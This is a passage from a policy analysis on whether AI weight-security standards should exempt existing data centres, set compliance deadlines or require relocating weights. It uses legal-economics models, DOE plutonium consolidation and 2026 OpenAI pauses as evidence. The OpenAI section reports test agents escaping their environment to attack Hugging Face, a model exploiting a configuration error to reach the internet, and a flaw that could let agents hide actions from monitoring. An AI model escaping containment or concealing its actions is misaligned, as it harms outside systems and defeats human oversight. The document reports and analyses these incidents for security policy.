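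A single deadline for all sites is much easier to defend for some requirements than for others. Bruce Huber finds that lawmakers sometimes demand immediate compliance from old and new alike, for example when complying takes only a payment or a new procedure. Limiting staff access and keeping a register of every copy of the weights are such procedures.

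## The view that strict standards should fall on new sites and leave existing ones until they are rebuilt

A less disruptive approach would apply a strict standard only to new sites and exempt existing ones until an upgrade trigger, like the one in M-25-03, makes them count as new. Supporters can accept that old sites are less secure. They think money and effort do more good at new sites, that owners who followed the old rules deserve some protection, and that old sites will soon matter much less. The full case combines points that security specialists and economists have made separately, often about other industries.

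### Security at the design stage

An owner can't move a finished data centre away from a road, a neighbouring building or an unreliable government. For this reason, the 2026 *Data Center Security Principles* from the Security Industry Association, a trade body, advise companies to involve security staff before they buy land or sign a lease. Otherwise, the owner may have to rely on "excessive or cost prohibitive compensating measures".

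The UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), which advises on physical security, similarly warns in *Data centre physical perimeter and building risks for owners* (2023) that mistakes during design and construction can affect the security of the finished site. Some of its examples would be easier to correct later than others. Adding a grille to a large cooling duct is a fairly small job, but moving a badly placed cable chamber means digging up the cables. NPSA also tells builders to keep sensitive details out of public planning applications, but upgrading an older site can't make its plans secret again if they are already public.

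Neither source gives prices. In the earlier invented example, an owner could spend $50 million to build in stronger protection or $150 million to add it later. A difference of that size is a good reason to be strict with every new site, but upgrading an old site could still be good value, depending on how much risk the $150 million removes.

### Where engineers do the most good

The next argument assumes that engineers who can secure a site against state attackers are too scarce to work on every site at once. Suppose a developer has one old site with a 10% chance of theft each year and is planning three new ones, each of which will have the same risk without extra work. The engineers can cut the risk at any site to 1%, but upgrading the old site takes as much labour as securing all three new ones.

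| What the engineers work on | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.4% |
| The old site | 27.8% |
| The three new sites | 12.7% |
| The three new sites, then the old one | 3.9% |

The engineers should clearly start with the new sites, but this only settles the order of the work. Once the new sites are secure, the old site accounts for most of the remaining risk, and the developer has no reason to leave it alone if the engineers are free. However, companies keep starting new sites, so the engineers may not be free for years.

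Kumar Sokka also thinks new sites need the most attention. In *The US is set to delete a datacentre security rule. Bad timing*, a 2026 article in Computer Weekly, he predicts that established operators will keep paying for security at their existing facilities after the federal rule expires, because of their contracts and their own caution. He is more worried about the private AI sites that companies are designing and equipping very quickly. He says a company can quietly cut physical security at these sites to save money or time, and that physical security is "the hardest to retrofit once the concrete is poured".

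Sokka is chief executive of Acre Security, which sells physical security systems, so he has a commercial interest in persuading builders to spend more on them. Neither he nor the Security Industry Association asks for existing sites to be exempt. He is confident that existing sites will keep the protection they have, but they could do so and still be far below SL4. It is doubtful whether some federal sites will do even that, since NASA reported data centres without security cameras while the rule was still in force.

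### Owners who relied on the old rules

An owner who designed a hall to the standards of 2021 may have borrowed money and signed long leases on the assumption that the hall would remain usable. The usual argument for protecting such owners is that they will stop investing if governments change the rules. Shavell doesn't accept this argument for harmful activities. He reasons that companies that meet a safety standard usually don't pay for the harm they still cause, so they already invest too much in these activities, and discouraging some of that investment may be useful. He accepts that forcing owners to replace working safety equipment can waste money.

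Reliance is a stronger argument if owners could not protect themselves. Kaplow argued that they could buy insurance. Shavell (2014), in *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change*, replies that insurance against legal change is largely unavailable, mainly because a new law causes losses to many owners at once. He concludes that new standards should generally be somewhat weaker than would otherwise be best. This would help the owners of old halls, but it does not justify exempting anyone. The argument also matters more for a small landlord with one data centre than for a technology company whose many shareholders would share the loss.

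### Shavell's test for an exemption

Shavell's 2008 paper gives a more precise test of when owners who complied with an old rule should be allowed to keep following it. His model has two periods. In the first, an owner buys a safety device without knowing how much harm an accident would cause. By the second, the size of the harm is known, and the regulator must decide whether the owner should replace the device. The goal is to minimise the sum of safety spending and expected harm.

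In one of his examples, the old device leaves a 7% chance of an accident that would cause $700,000 of harm, so the expected harm is $49,000. A new device costs $20,000 and lowers the chance to 5%. Replacing the old device would cost society $55,000 ($20,000 plus $35,000 of expected harm), so the owner should keep it. If the harm turns out to be $900,000, the best new device costs $22,000 and lowers the chance to 4%. Keeping the old device then costs $63,000 and replacing it costs $58,000, so the owner should replace it. A company that enters the business in the second period has no old device and should buy the new one in either case.

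With Shavell's extensions to the model, an exemption is worthwhile when:

(p_old − p_new) × H < C + T − S − M

Here p_old and p_new are the chances of an accident with the old and new devices, and H is the harm. C is the price of the new device, T the cost of disruption during the change, S the resale value of the old device and M the cost of maintaining it.

In the earlier invented example, upgrading an existing AI site costs $150 million, including disruption, and cuts the yearly chance of theft from 10% to 1%. If the upgrade lasts five years, the chance of at least one theft over that period falls from about 41% to 5%, so the upgrade is worthwhile if a theft would cause more than about $416 million of harm. The same protection costs $50 million at a new site with the same risks, so it is worthwhile there if the harm would exceed about $139 million. If the harm is between these two amounts,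 the regulator should require the protection at the new site and exempt the old one. If it is above $416 million, both sites should have the protection.

Gemini Ultra reportedly cost nearly $200 million to train, which falls between the two, but training cost is a poor measure of the harm from a theft because the developer keeps its own copy. Nobody knows how much damage a thief could do with the model. Even a 5% chance of a $10 billion loss is an average loss of $500 million, enough to justify the upgrade in this example. Shavell assumes for convenience that society cares only about the average loss. If society especially wants to avoid very large losses, the case for an exemption is even weaker.

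#### Does weight theft meet his conditions?

Shavell would exempt only durable precautions, such as equipment or features of a building. A company can change how often its staff check a tank for leaks at any time, so he would apply new inspection rules to everyone. At an AI site, shielded walls are durable, but the list of people who may read the weights can be changed at any time. Staff training is partly durable, like an airline's investment in teaching its mechanics a set procedure. Shavell finds a similar division in US property rules. A house that is too close to the road under a new rule can usually stay, but owners of old properties often have to add safety fencing.

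Shavell also assumes in his basic model that owners have already reduced some of the risk. No binding rule on weight theft applied to most AI sites when their owners built them, and some owners did much more to prevent it than others. According to Shavell, an exemption can still make sense for an owner who took no precautions, but only because adding precautions to a running site is more disruptive than including them in a new one.

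The model fits weight theft badly in two ways. First, better security at new sites can send attackers to old ones, whereas a new factory's filters don't make an old factory pollute more. A strict rule for new sites can therefore raise p_old, which the model treats as fixed. Second, developers keep loading more capable AI models onto the same site, and the harm from a theft rises each time. A regulator who exempts a site in 2027 would need to repeat the calculation for every later AI model. Shavell himself criticises the open-ended exemption for ageing US power plants and would prefer to set a time limit or require new evidence for continuing it.

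Shavell disagrees with Kaplow about whether exemptions discourage owners from preparing for stricter rules. He argues that if regulators already prescribe the equipment, owners have no choice that a future exemption could distort. He concedes in a footnote that regulators don't control everything that affects risk. Kaplow is probably right about AI sites, because regulators control so little there that most owners can decide for themselves how secure to make a new hall.

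### How quickly old sites become a small share

Supporters of exempting existing sites also expect the problem to shrink as companies build more. If AI computing capacity grows by a factor of 2.5 each year and companies retire none of it, the sites that existed at the start hold 40% of the total after one year, 16% after two and 6.4% after three.

Current growth is close to that. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that total computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. In another analysis, it found that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. The latest figures in its *Data Insights* are a little lower. In November 2026, it reported that computing capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year, and the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If sales grow at a steady rate and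 old chips stay in use, installed capacity eventually grows at that rate too.

Growth could also slow. Epoch AI sees some signs of this in chip sales, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. The last row of the table below shows what happens if the total triples in the year before the rule and yearly additions then stay flat.

| Growth after the rule takes effect | Old sites' share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
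|---|---|---|---|
| Total grows 2.5 times a year | 40% | 16% | 6.4% |
| Total triples every year | 33% | 11% | 3.7% |
| Yearly additions stay flat | 60% | 43% | 33% |

The share would fall faster if owners retired old chips, but they seem to keep them for several years. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing power on long-term contracts, so its chips remain in use for multiple years. This suggests that many exempt chips would still be running at the end of the period in the table, though it doesn't give an average lifespan.

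The calculation also assumes that all growth happens at new sites, but companies also expand existing ones. According to Epoch AI's list of large data centres, the computing power of Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, grew from the equivalent of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips in June 2025 to 690,000 in March 2026. If the exemption covers expansions of existing sites, those sites' share will fall much more slowly than in the table, or might not fall at all.

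Sites under construction raise a similar problem. Meta's Hyperion had no computing capacity in April 2026 but is due to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, nearly five times the size of the largest site running in May 2026. A rule that treated Hyperion as existing would exempt one of the largest sites planned. Shavell warns that companies may enter a business early to gain exempt status. If lawmakers announced a cut-off date a year ahead, ordinary growth would multiply the exempt capacity by about 2.5 in that year, even without a rush to beat the deadline.

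### Sites that stay as they are

The main reply to the turnover argument is that a site's risk does not shrink with its share of computing power, because a thief needs only one copy of the weights. Suppose the old site in the earlier example, with its 10% yearly chance of theft, drops to 6.4% of the developer's computing power after three years. If the developer keeps covered weights there, the yearly risk is still 10%, because the site itself has not changed. The chance of at least one theft over the three years is about 27%.

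Supporters can answer that an upgrade trigger will bring the sites that matter under the strict standards. The computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that continues and today's largest data centre never expands, in three years it will have about one thirty-fifth of the capacity of the largest one. A developer that wants to train the largest models there will have to add chips, power and cooling, and the site will then count as new.

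Shavell's model also helps explain why an upgrade is a good time to apply the new standard. In one example, a new safety device would prevent $27,000 of expected harm at a factory. It costs $22,000, plus $8,000 for the disruption of installing it, so it isn't worth buying. If the factory has already stopped work for a renovation, the disruption costs only $1,000 and the device becomes worthwhile. Replacing the chips in a data hall could provide a similar opportunity.

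Such a trigger would probably apply to New Carlisle. It would also cover OpenAI's site in Abilene, which Oracle owns and which grew from about 130,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025 to 510,000 in May 2026. But it might not cover Colossus 1, which SpaceXAI owns and Anthropic uses. That site had about 280,000 H100-equivalents in July 2025 and, after a temporary dip, the same number in May 2026. Epoch AI's list doesn't show which models are on each site, but 280,000 H100-equivalents is a lot of computing power. A developer could keep serving a covered model from a site that size without expanding it, and an archive of checkpoints needs even fewer changes.

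Owners can also avoid a trigger. Shavell shows that if owners lose the exemption by spending more than a set amount on changes, some will spend just under that amount. The owner of a data hall might replace the chips in small batches or put off useful repairs.

Lawmakers could close most of these gaps by also treating an old hall as new once a developer loads a covered model trained after the rule took effect, even if the owner has not altered the building. The exemption would then give the owner little relief, because it would last only until such a model arrived.

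## The view that existing sites should meet the standard by a deadline or give up the weights

A third approach gives existing sites extra time but no permanent exemption. By a set date, each site must meet the standard or stop holding covered weights. A site can upgrade in stages, with early deadlines for controls that are quick to install, later deadlines for slower ones, and compensating controls in the meantime. Alternatively, it can move the covered weights to a more secure site.

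A fixed date covers sites that an upgrade trigger would miss, such as an archive that never expands. If owners can choose between upgrading and giving up the weights, the regulator doesn't need to know what every upgrade would cost. Suppose an upgrade costs $150 million, as in the earlier invented example, and a hall earns $60 million a year more from covered models than from other work. Ignoring interest, an owner who plans to run the hall for five more years would earn an extra $300 million by upgrading, and should pay for it. If the hall has only two years left, the extra income is $120 million and giving up the weights is cheaper. Owners usually know these figures better than a regulator does, but they have much less reason to count the harm a theft would do to others, so the regulator still has to set the standard and the date.

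### Staged upgrades

Work that takes longer gets a later deadline. A timetable might require a register of every copy of the weights within three months and isolated storage within three years. Until a hardware limit on outgoing data is installed, the owner could set a similar limit in software as a partial substitute. This would slow down a thief who has stolen an employee's password, but not one who has taken control of the software itself.

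The best evidence on how long the early stages would take is RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026. It sets out SL3 as 262 controls adapted from SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security and privacy controls. RAND's controls address 31 attack methods that it considers highly feasible, and are designed so that a company could introduce them step by step within six to 12 months.

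On RAND's estimate, a one-year deadline for SL3 looks reasonable. A list of controls also gives an auditor something to check, which would make it harder for two companies to claim the same level with very different equipment. But companies that could meet the deadline might still miss it, and most US federal agencies missed their own one-year deadline. The estimate also gives little information about SL4 and SL5.

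For SL5, Sella Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national programme. Nevo, who was one of the authors of RAND's 2024 study, wants US agencies and AI companies to develop better security for hardware, software, staff and buildings, along with shared services such as realistic attack exercises every quarter. He thinks each part would be useful even if the others were delayed. The work on buildings has three phases:

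- A feasibility study would assess whether existing government and commercial sites are suitable for retrofitting, and draw up detailed construction requirements.
- Small pilot sites would run models but not carry out pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Engineers would use them to test security technology and solve design problems, and the government could run sensitive work there.
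- The government would then build full-scale SL5 facilities for tens of billions of dollars. It would own them and operate them in partnership with companies, much as it does with the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

Nevo wants the country to have the option of SL5 in case AI becomes important enough to national security. He leaves open whether companies would have to adopt it, and he doesn't propose a deadline for existing sites. However, two of his arguments support a common deadline. Companies bear only a fraction of the harm from a theft, so they spend too little on preventing it. A company that spends heavily on its own also falls behind competitors that don't. A common deadline would remove that disadvantage, at least among companies under the same law.

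Nevo also writes that no existing facility can make full use of frontier AI systems while defending them against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. If he is right, most owners facing an SL5 deadline in the next few years would have to give up the weights, and developers would need somewhere else to put them. Some could go to his pilot sites, which he describes as "emergency" facilities for models found only after training to need strong protection. These sites would be too limited to pretrain a successor.

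### What a late deadline costs

The risk during a staged upgrade depends heavily on the early stages. As an invented example, suppose an old site has a 10% chance of theft each year, quick controls cut this to 4%, and meeting the full standard cuts it to 1%.

| Plan for the old site | Chance of at least one theft from it in five years |
|---|---|
| No change | 41.0% |
| Full standard after three years, nothing before | 28.6% |
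| Quick controls after six months, full standard after three years | 16.0% |
| The same plan, but quick controls a year late | 21.3% |
| The same plan, but full standard two years late | 21.1% |
| Weights removed after six months | 5.1% |

In this example, delaying the quick controls by one year does slightly more damage than delaying the full standard by two years. A regulator with few inspectors should therefore concentrate on the early deadlines, even though the later ones involve more money and will probably cause more arguments.

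Relocation has the lowest risk in the table, but the figure excludes any added risk at the site that receives the weights. It is also based on the developer finding and deleting every copy at the old site within six months. If that takes two years, the chance of theft from the old site rises to 19%, which is higher than the risk under a staged upgrade that stays on schedule.

As with an immediate rule, a regulator may excuse a late site to avoid shutting down a widely used service. Giving up the weights is a milder penalty than closing the site, so a regulator is more likely to insist on it. But this works only if the developer can run the model elsewhere.

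### Moving nuclear material out of old sites

The US Department of Energy (DOE) faced a similar choice over its plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which terrorists could use to make a nuclear weapon. A classified DOE document called the design basis threat sets out how strong an attack the department's sites must withstand. According to GAO, the attacks of 11 September 2001 made the existing version obsolete. DOE issued a new version in May 2003, with a deadline in fiscal year 2006. It revised the document again in October 2004, and GAO gives 2008 as the date for meeting the new requirements.

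The sites were therefore working towards a standard that kept changing. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, reported that fewer than half of eleven sites would have enough security by the 2008 deadline. According to an unreleased GAO briefing it cited, the sites would be at greater risk until the new security was in place. A standard for AI sites could also change while sites are working to meet it, since attackers are becoming more capable and a site may take years to rebuild.

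Guarding the material was expensive. The most sensitive sites had alarms, fences, vaults and guards with automatic weapons, and the tougher threat standard raised the cost. DOE decided to move the material to fewer sites and dispose of what it no longer needed. GAO's *Securing U.S. Nuclear Material* (2007) describes a draft plan to cut the number of sites holding the most dangerous category from ten, spread across eight states, to five.

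| Expense | DOE's estimate |
|---|---|
| Upgrading security and storing plutonium at Hanford, in Washington State, through 2018 | $831 million |
| Securing and storing material at Lawrence Livermore, in California, from fiscal year 2007 through 2014 | $464 million |
| Secure transport of plutonium to the Savannah River Site, in South Carolina | About $116 million |
| A plant at Savannah River to mix plutonium with molten glass for disposal | $300 million to $500 million, plus $75 million a year to run |

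Moving the plutonium was much cheaper than guarding it where it was. Disposal was expensive, but DOE would have had to pay for that or for indefinite storage wherever the plutonium was. The case for moving the plutonium out of Hanford was especially strong because the plutonium store was the last one there that needed the highest level of protection. Emptying it would save several hundred million dollars in security upgrades.

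#### Why the move took so long

DOE set up a committee in 2005 to plan the work. Nearly two years later, the committee had drafted only two of its eight plans, and consolidation across the whole complex had not begun. GAO found several causes:

- The committee had three chairs between January and November 2005, and it was unclear who could approve its plans.
- DOE's inventory data were usually six to 18 months old. When the committee asked the sites directly, it learned of uranium at one site that had no disposal route, which delayed the uranium plan.
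- The law barred DOE from shipping plutonium to Savannah River until it had sent Congress a disposal plan. DOE did so in September 2007, although its strategy had hardly changed since 2005.

Most of these were management problems, and a developer moving weights could have the same ones. A RAND study of how the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors enforce security standards includes leadership among the foundations of an effective system. DOE agreed with GAO's recommendations but thought GAO gave it too little credit. DOE said the plutonium shipments would begin in early October 2007.

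Savannah River wasn't fully ready either. Hanford had planned to send plutonium in a form that Savannah River had no plans to store. According to GAO, DOE had also intended to monitor plutonium in a building there that wasn't secure enough for all of the work, and in April 2005 it announced an upgrade to the storage facility instead. Relocation therefore still required upgrades, but at fewer sites.

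Sandia National Laboratory in New Mexico was quicker. It had been working under its own plan since 2004, and POGO reported that its nuclear material left in February 2008. That was ten months before the committee's target date for completing its eight plans, a date GAO expected the committee to miss. POGO argued that Livermore's nuclear material could be gone by early 2009.

#### How weights differ from plutonium

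Weights are much easier to transport than plutonium because a developer can send an encrypted copy over a network. But when DOE ships a container of plutonium, the old site no longer has it, whereas the original weights stay behind until someone deletes them, and an inspector can't easily prove that no copies are left. DOE struggled to keep an up-to-date inventory even of material it could physically count, so a reliable register of copies should probably come before any deadline for moving them.

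Nuclear material and model weights share another problem, which is that someone may ask to keep a small amount. The part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons wanted to keep about 45 kilograms of uranium-233 for future use, and any site that received it would have needed the most expensive level of security. Similarly, a research team could want to keep one copy of a covered model at the old site for experiments.

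Relocation can also weaken the case for protecting the old site in the meantime. An owner who expects to lose the weights in a year won't want to spend $150 million on the building, and DOE hoped to avoid this kind of spending at Hanford. If the move takes four years, the weights have only the old protection during that time. A regulator could reduce that risk by requiring the quick controls even at sites about to give up their weights.

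### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI applied a similar rule to particular activities of its own, rather than to sites. In July, AI agents it was testing had escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The following month, OpenAI decided it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in a different model, Astra, which was still in development.

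OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced stricter controls for work on such models, including isolated test environments, restricted network access, and stronger protection and encryption of the weights. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new controls. Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns* described this as one of the first times an AI developer had publicly held back a model's development over security.

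The table below also draws on OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026). The last row is from The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Reinforcement learning is training in which a model improves through trial and reward.

| What OpenAI stopped | When it stopped | When it resumed |
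|---|---|---|
| Running frontier models on research clusters with the ability to execute code or use tools that could reach the internet | Immediately after the July incident | One workload at a time, some under new controls and others only after further changes |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | After the July incident | After two weeks |
| Internal work on Astra that did not meet the stricter controls | 7 August | Some had resumed by 18 August, but a significant number of workloads were still paused |
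| The largest planned reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra | On hold as of 18 August | 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | August | Still on hold on 1 September |
| Training of its most capable models, after another incident | September | 1 October |

These pauses show that a leading developer can halt valuable work until it meets a new standard. They also show an advantage of applying the rule to each workload. OpenAI could restart compliant work while engineers moved the rest to more secure environments, starting with safety and alignment research. A regulator could likewise ban covered models from an old site while other work there continues.

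OpenAI wrote that the changes came with "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored. The largest run restarted three weeks after the announcement, but the main changes OpenAI described were to software, networks and monitoring. We therefore can't infer much from those three weeks about how long a developer would have to stop if it lacked a shielded hall.

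The purpose was also different, because OpenAI mainly wanted to stop its models from attacking other systems, whereas a weight-security standard is meant to prevent theft. Some controls serve both purposes. An isolated network, for example, makes it harder for a model to escape and for a thief to extract the weights. But pausing a training run leaves its existing checkpoints in place, so a theft standard would have to cover those files as well as the work that uses them.

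OpenAI also set the rule, chose when to apply it and decided when it had complied. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the AI safety group Palisade Research, thought OpenAI should have paused Astra sooner after the Hugging Face attack, according to Techlusive's *Why OpenAI paused work on Astra AI model after internal cybersecurity tests* (2026). Less than five weeks after the largest run restarted, OpenAI had already been through a second pause because a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

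METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that study AI safety, also reported in October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported that they had not verified the fixes. A legal deadline would need inspections after the date as well as before it, since a site that meets the standard can later fall below it.

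### Fewer sites and larger targets

If developers respond to a deadline by moving their weights, more of the most valuable models will end up at a few sites. Critics of relocation worry that this makes each site a more attractive target. This concern is weaker for copies of a single model. Dividing a state's plutonium between ten stores limits how much a thief can take from one of them, but a thief who breaks into any site that holds a copy of a model gets the whole model.

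Concentration is more worrying when several developers share a site. Suppose five developers each keep one model at a separate site with a 2% yearly chance of theft. On average, thieves steal 0.1 models a year, and if the risks are independent, the chance of losing all five in one year is about three in a billion. If the developers move to a shared site with a 1% risk, where a successful thief takes everything, the average falls to 0.05 models a year, but the chance of losing all five rises to 1%.

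The shared site has the lower average loss as long as its yearly risk stays below 2%. The risk could be higher than that if every state that wants any of the five models attacks the same site, but it could be well below 1% if the developers pool their best security engineers. It isn't clear which effect would be larger. If losing all five models to one rival state would be more than five times as bad as losing one, the shared site is worthwhile only if its risk is well below 2%.

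A regulator can keep much of the benefit of relocation without making all developers share one site. Each developer could have a few compliant sites of its own, with a backup at a second site in case of fire or a long power cut. This costs more than sharing, but one break-in would expose only one developer's models.

#### Finding enough computing power

Relocation also requires enough chips at the compliant sites. Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing capacity, 40 of them at sites that meet the standard, and needs 60 for covered models. On the day of the deadline, it must cut its work on those models by a third. If its total capacity and its needs both grow by a factor of 2.5 each year, and all the new capacity meets the standard, the shortage ends after a little over five months. If it starts with only 10 units at compliant sites, the shortage lasts between ten and eleven months.

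A year's notice would therefore let this developer avoid the shortage, even if it started with ten compliant units. Developers that grow more slowly would need longer. The share of new capacity that meets the standard matters even more. If only half does, the compliant share of total capacity never reaches the 60% that the developer needs, however fast it grows. The developer would have to keep asking for extensions or use its most capable models less. A deadline for old sites is therefore unlikely to work unless most new sites already meet the standard.

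## What an exemption for existing AI sites would leave exposed

An exemption leaves a weakness in place only if the new standard would have removed it. Some weaknesses are as common at new sites as at old ones, because today's general security standards were not written for AI training.

### Gaps at old and new sites alike

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares widely used standards with the needs of sites that train frontier models. The think tank examined NIST's SP 800-53, the international standard ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, a set of audit criteria for service companies, among others. It found that they work well for ordinary data centres but leave six gaps at training sites:

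- Internal traffic: most data in a training cluster moves between chips, so inspecting what enters and leaves the network catches much less than it does elsewhere.
- Management systems: an intruder who controls the tools for running the machines can affect the whole cluster.
- Hardware and firmware: a cluster depends on many specialised components from a few suppliers, so buyers have little power to demand better security.
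- Checkpoints: the standards do not sufficiently cover who may read or change them.
- Detection and response: ordinary monitoring tools may not cope with the volume of data, and stopping a run to investigate wastes expensive computing time.
- Emanations: the standards rarely ask for enough protection against eavesdropping on equipment signals, except at classified sites.

If lawmakers required new sites only to follow ISO/IEC 27001, a new site could comply and still have all six gaps, so exempting old sites would make little difference. The exemption matters more if the new standard fills the gaps. For instance, the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues calls for shielded racks around the systems that process covered models and for encryption of data passing between chips. An exempt site would have neither unless its owner chose to add them.

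The foundation studied only training sites with one owner and one tenant, so its findings may not apply to shared halls or to sites that serve users.

### Copies that leave a new site

A developer can train a model at a compliant site and then send copies to an exempt one to serve users, run tests or keep a backup. The SL5 draft places every system that works directly on covered weights in a "weight enclave", an isolated part of the network inside a single building. A physical limit restricts how much data can leave the enclave over the network, and larger transfers have to travel on encrypted storage devices. Running the model in a second building requires a second enclave there. RAND also has an SL5 design for sites that serve models, which includes gateways that let data through in only one direction. If the law exempts the second building, the copy loses all this protection when it arrives.

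Serving is probably the most common reason to send weights to an older hall. Lee (2025) notes in *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* that companies are putting new training sites in remote areas near power plants, while serving sites can be closer to cities. In April 2024, about half of the United States' more than 2,500 data centres were in Northern Virginia, Northern California and Dallas, where operators could offer quick responses. A developer that wants fast service in those places may find it easier to rent space in an existing hall than to build one.

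The risk added by a copy of the weights depends on how the old site uses it. To serve users, the site has to keep the weights loaded in the chips' memory for as long as the service runs. Testers also need access, and may need to run unusual software. A backup only has to be stored on a disk, so the developer can encrypt it and keep the key at the new site. Someone who stole the disk would also have to steal the key to use the model. An exemption limited to encrypted backups would therefore leave little exposed, provided the keys are kept elsewhere.

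### Checkpoint storage

Hardware in AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to Guo and Tomlinson, so a long training run needs frequent checkpoints. A 90-day run that saves a checkpoint every hour produces 2,160. Even if the developer keeps only one a week, about a dozen remain at the end.

Large sites also spread their data over several kinds of storage, from fast disks beside the chips to cheaper systems for rarely used files. A checkpoint may move to the cheaper storage after a few weeks, and a developer could well keep that storage at an older site. An exemption would then cover the checkpoints of a model that the developer trained entirely under the new rules.

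The Foundation for American Innovation recommends treating every place that holds checkpoints as a highly privileged system, with strong controls on who can read the files and on any changes to them. Much of this work involves permissions and software, so a site's age is a poor reason to exempt it. New sites need the same controls, and a standard that doesn't mention checkpoints would not bring them about at new or existing sites.

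### Shared management networks and staff accounts

The most serious exposures let an intruder move from an exempt site to a compliant one. Most servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that works independently of the server's operating system and lets administrators remotely restart the machine, change its start-up settings and update its firmware. If an exempt site and a compliant one share the network that connects these controllers, or share administrator accounts, an intruder who breaks into the exempt site may gain control of machines at the compliant one.

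In the earlier example of four sites, removing the weights from the old site lowered the yearly chance of theft from 12.7% to 3.0%. But if intruders still have a 10% chance of breaking into the old site, and half the time can get from there into the others through a shared network, the yearly chance of theft is about 7.8%, more than twice what the developer expected.

Separating the networks and accounts would remove this route without any rebuilding. The exemption could apply only to old sites that nobody can use to administer a new one. The developer would need extra staff time and lose some convenience, since companies link their sites partly so that one team can run them all.

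Suppliers' accounts need the same treatment. *Data Center Security* (2026), a guide from the law firm WilmerHale, advises data centre builders to switch off remote access by default and to allow it only with approval, time limits and monitoring. It advises owners of running sites to check which vendors, contractors and tenants can reach their systems, and to look for suppliers, firmware and control systems that several sites share. If a cooling contractor uses one password for ten sites, that password is a weakness at all ten, even if the developer has separated everything else.

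### Older chips and shared halls

Many older AI chips cannot hide the weights from the server they are attached to, so an intruder who takes over the server may be able to read the weights while the model runs. Newer chips with the right settings would put another barrier in the intruder's way.

New chips narrow this gap but do not close it. Thiergart and colleagues point out that memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a secure area in the server's main processor, and that manufacturers do not claim to protect against physical tampering. An exemption would leave an old site exposed to some attacks on servers that a new site could stop, though both would remain vulnerable to a skilled attacker with enough time alone in the hall.

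Sharing a hall adds further risks. If the operator does not properly clear a chip's memory between jobs, the next customer may read what the last one left there. A customer may also break out of the software meant to keep customers apart. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-party "trust dilemma" in which the model's owner wants to protect the weights, the users want to protect their data, and the operator has to protect the site from both. Confidential computing would help all three, but older chips may not support it.

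The security company Lava Labs found that traditional and new AI data centres have largely similar risks, but that AI makes the weaknesses easier to exploit and the damage wider, SecurityWeek reports. Operators are also serving unrelated customers on systems designed for people who trusted each other. A new building can have this problem too if it runs the same software. A rule could address it at sites of any age by requiring separate machines for covered weights, which most operators could arrange without waiting for new chips.

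### Staff vetted under older rules

An exempt site might keep employees whom the developer checked years ago for a less sensitive job. The SL5 draft sorts staff into five levels according to their access. Everyone gets a basic background check. Staff at the top two levels and the people who vouch for them also go through interviews, which the developer verifies. Only people with the highest clearance may enter the most sensitive areas unescorted, and even they must work in pairs.

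Under an exemption for the whole site, staff at the old hall could keep handling covered weights without the vetting required at new sites. If they can also log in to a new site, the weaker vetting affects both sites. Since people move between jobs, the simplest rule would require vetting for anyone who can access covered weights, wherever they work.

A new site would still not be safe from its own employees. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether private companies can vet people well enough for SL5 or need government help. Guo and Tomlinson also count AI agents, a newer kind of insider, because these can act on their own inside the system. An old rule about background checks doesn't cover what access to give a piece of software, and a new rule might not either.

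### Tampering with training

Besides copying the weights, an intruder could alter the training data or a checkpoint so that the finished model has a hidden flaw. The Foundation for American Innovation found that companies lack even a common vocabulary for such incidents, which makes it hard to write rules or plan a response.

An exempt site may put compliant sites at risk through the files it sends them. A developer might prepare training data at an exempt site and then train the model at a compliant one. Encryption can protect the data in transit, and the new site can verify that nobody has changed it since it left. But if an intruder altered the data before it left, it will still pass that check. Limiting the exemption to sites without covered weights would not help, because a site that only prepares data may never hold any.

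The SL5 draft requires outside data to wait in a separate area until it has passed automatic checks and human review, though it acknowledges that no known method reliably detects the work of a skilled attacker. The requirement would still be useful when data moves from an exempt site to a compliant one, because the developer could treat the exempt site as an outside source.

Hardware may be compromised before it reaches a site, whether the site is old or new. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* warns that AI data centres depend on some components made in China, which rivals could exploit, and recommends that governments map these dependencies and move production elsewhere. Old and new sites that buy from the same factories share this risk, so exempting old sites would affect it only if the stricter rule covered suppliers.

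### Physical attack and the Gulf drone strikes

In early March 2026, drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. AWS said that the strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and that water from firefighting caused further damage (Chan 2026, *Iran’s revenge*, Associated Press). Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps claimed responsibility (Haranas 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

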